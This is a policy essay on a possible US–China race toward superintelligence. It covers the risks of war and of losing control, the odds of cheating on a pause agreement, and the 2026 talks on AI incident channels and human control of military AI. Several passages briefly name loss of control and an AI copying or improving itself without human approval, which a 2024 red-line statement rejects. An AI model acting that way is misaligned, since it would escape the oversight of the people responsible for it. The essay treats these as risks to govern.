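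The argument's weakest point is that the threat of attack depends on the rival also believing in superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But the danger of losing control remains even if an attack is unlikely, and the United States has much less reason to hurry if its rival does not believe in superintelligence.

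Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race: another country could win it, it could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. They think war could start by mistake. Governments can count a rival's missiles but can only guess how much an AI system adds to its strength, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Each might also fear that the other's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome countermeasures against such detection, but a government that wrongly feared it could still attack first. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger because the United States and China already risk a conflict there.

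The strongest case for racing is that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024 and thought the United States could then negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might not remain peaceful while losing the race, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way. The second objection applies to the current administration rather than to the strategy.

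Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. But China could change course or hide a project. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with investment of more than $53 billion. This is a company's plan rather than a national programme, but it shows that companies outside the United States also have this aim.

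If the United States slowed down because China was not racing, it would need to know quickly if China started. That is a good reason to watch Chinese data centres closely, but a weaker reason to race now, because Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

They think cooperation on safety research could succeed even if talks on limits fail, since no country wants its rival to lose control of AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but some AI safety research would be less safe to share.

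### Would either side cheat?

An agreement needs fewer checks when both sides fear a disaster. In the first row of the table, suppose both states have promised to pause and C is 1. A state that keeps its promise can expect 0.5, while one that secretly races can expect about 0.57 if nobody notices. If the other state finds out early enough to race on equal terms, each can expect only 0.275.

Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of early discovery is below about 24%. For a government with a C of 0, the threshold is 72%. Together, the satellites, inspectors, supply records and insiders described earlier would have a 76% chance of exposing a secret project, just enough to deter even that government. If only two of these checks worked, the chance would fall to 51%, enough to deter only the more fearful government.

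This assumes that the state that kept its promise could restart immediately and had lost no ground. If it had closed laboratories and dispersed its staff, it would discover the cheating too late to remove the other state's advantage. A country might therefore insist on keeping its researchers together and its chips in working order, even though this would also make its own cheating easier.

China would also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can make a political agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, less than three years after President Obama's government negotiated it. Roussel and colleagues add that the four-year election cycle can give the governing party short-term goals that conflict with the country's long-term interests.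 China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but if they broke a promise, foreigners would be less likely to learn of it from journalists or courts.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang found the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

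The United States and China discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments published accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two accounts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

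The two governments' accounts differ in small but revealing ways. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used the term "AI".

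Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, the governments had still not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even without such rules, the channel may be useful in an emergency. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, a quick message could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But a government that feared embarrassment could decide that an incident was not serious enough to report.

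The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. The AI talks grew out of the trade talks, so a new dispute over tariffs could interrupt both.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, after that meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the exchange as scheduled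 for November. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session by early December.

The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding about military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Bessent described it on 20 November as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." The public account comes from Bessent, and Beijing does not appear to have published a matching text.

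*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The word "major" could cover a nuclear launch but not a swarm of drones. An officer who approved an AI system's targets after a few seconds would be involved in the decision but have little control over it. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because a country could switch a weapon from supervised to autonomous use by changing its software. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

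A talk commits a government only to listening, while a promise says what it will do. A checked obligation also gives the other side a way to find out whether it has done so. None of the steps so far has gone beyond a promise:

| Step | Date | Type | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold government talks on AI | May 2026 | Promise to talk | A detailed agenda |
| Exchange during trade consultations | September 2026 | Talk | Any public commitment on safety |
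| Channel for reporting AI incidents | September 2026 | Promise | Definitions, deadlines and staff |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | September 2026 | Promise to sign | Published details |
| Comparing tests for advanced models | Expected in November 2026 | Talk | Confirmation that it happened |
| Human control of major military actions | November 2026 | Promise, by Bessent's account | A joint text, definitions and checks |
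| Limits on training or research | None | None | An agreement of any kind |

Cold War diplomacy began in a similar way. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but they did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty. If AI diplomacy also took 24 years to get from a hotline to inspections, it would be far too slow if superintelligence arrives within ten years.

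### Resistance in Washington and Beijing

Trump wants to cooperate without slowing AI development. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

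The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that a moratorium in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China." Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among those who oppose regulation for fear of losing ground to competitors. They think some people who describe a race believe in it but others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

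The fear of falling behind China is a reasonable objection to the United States stopping alone. It is a much weaker objection to a limit that both countries accept and can check, because China would then have to stop too. An official who still opposed such a limit would have to argue that China could cheat undetected, or that the benefits of more capable AI are worth the risk.

Beijing condemned Amodei's essay on slowing AI but has been much warmer towards talks between governments. It called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These responses are compatible because Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's supply of chips, whereas China can join government talks as an equal without having to slow down.

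Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that many thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected more American controls whatever happened. If Chinese leaders share this view, they may see a proposed limit as a sign of weakness and wait for better terms.

One Chinese proposal for the November talks goes further than anything the governments have announced. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed three topics. The two countries would agree on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control, give other countries a voice in the discussion, and set rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it does not.

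A penalty for failing to report would move the incident channel closer to an obligation that is checked. But the proposal is commentary and does not commit Beijing to anything. It also covers only accidents, so a country could report every accident on time while building models as quickly as it liked. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the talks closer to regulating the companies.

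Some prominent Chinese scientists already support limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western experts signed a statement of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that an AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories included Xue Lan, who has led an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government, and Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award.

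Their support shows that fear of losing control of AI extends beyond the West, and it means American negotiators have people in China who share their concerns. But China's leaders can listen to these scientists and still decide that falling behind is the greater danger, much as Trump has done with the American researchers who want a slowdown.

### What other countries can add

The United States and China were among 28 countries that signed a declaration at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Roussel and colleagues credit the summit with prompting Britain and the United States to create public bodies for testing AI. These bodies, now called AISI and CAISI, have probably mattered more than the declaration because they can determine what a model can do. Later summits were less united. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final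 statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

The United Nations includes countries that the talks between Washington and Beijing leave out. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits, and could give governments a shared account of the danger, written by neither superpower. In the model, such an account could help if it convinced a sceptical government that the risk was 15% rather than 5%. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or limit what a developer trains, and both deal only with civilian AI.

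Some smaller states have more direct influence because the leading developers depend on Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese chips and data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Together these states could require every customer, American or Chinese, to accept the same safety checks. China would find this easier to accept than American export controls, which restrict companies by nationality. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Netherlands is an American ally, so neither could easily impose a condition that the United States opposed.

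Other countries might oppose limits. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times. A limit could stop China from offering these partners better models.

Smaller countries could also supply the inspectors. The United States would not want Chinese officials inside Anthropic's data centres, and China would not want Americans inside DeepSeek's. Inspectors from a country with no frontier developer would have less use for the secrets they saw, although each government would still worry that the other might recruit them as spies.

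US states could try some of these arrangements before Washington does. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first in building trust. California already requires its largest AI developers to report serious safety incidents. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but state officials could share their definitions and reporting forms with Chinese regulators. That would help define what counts as an incident, which the two national governments have left open.
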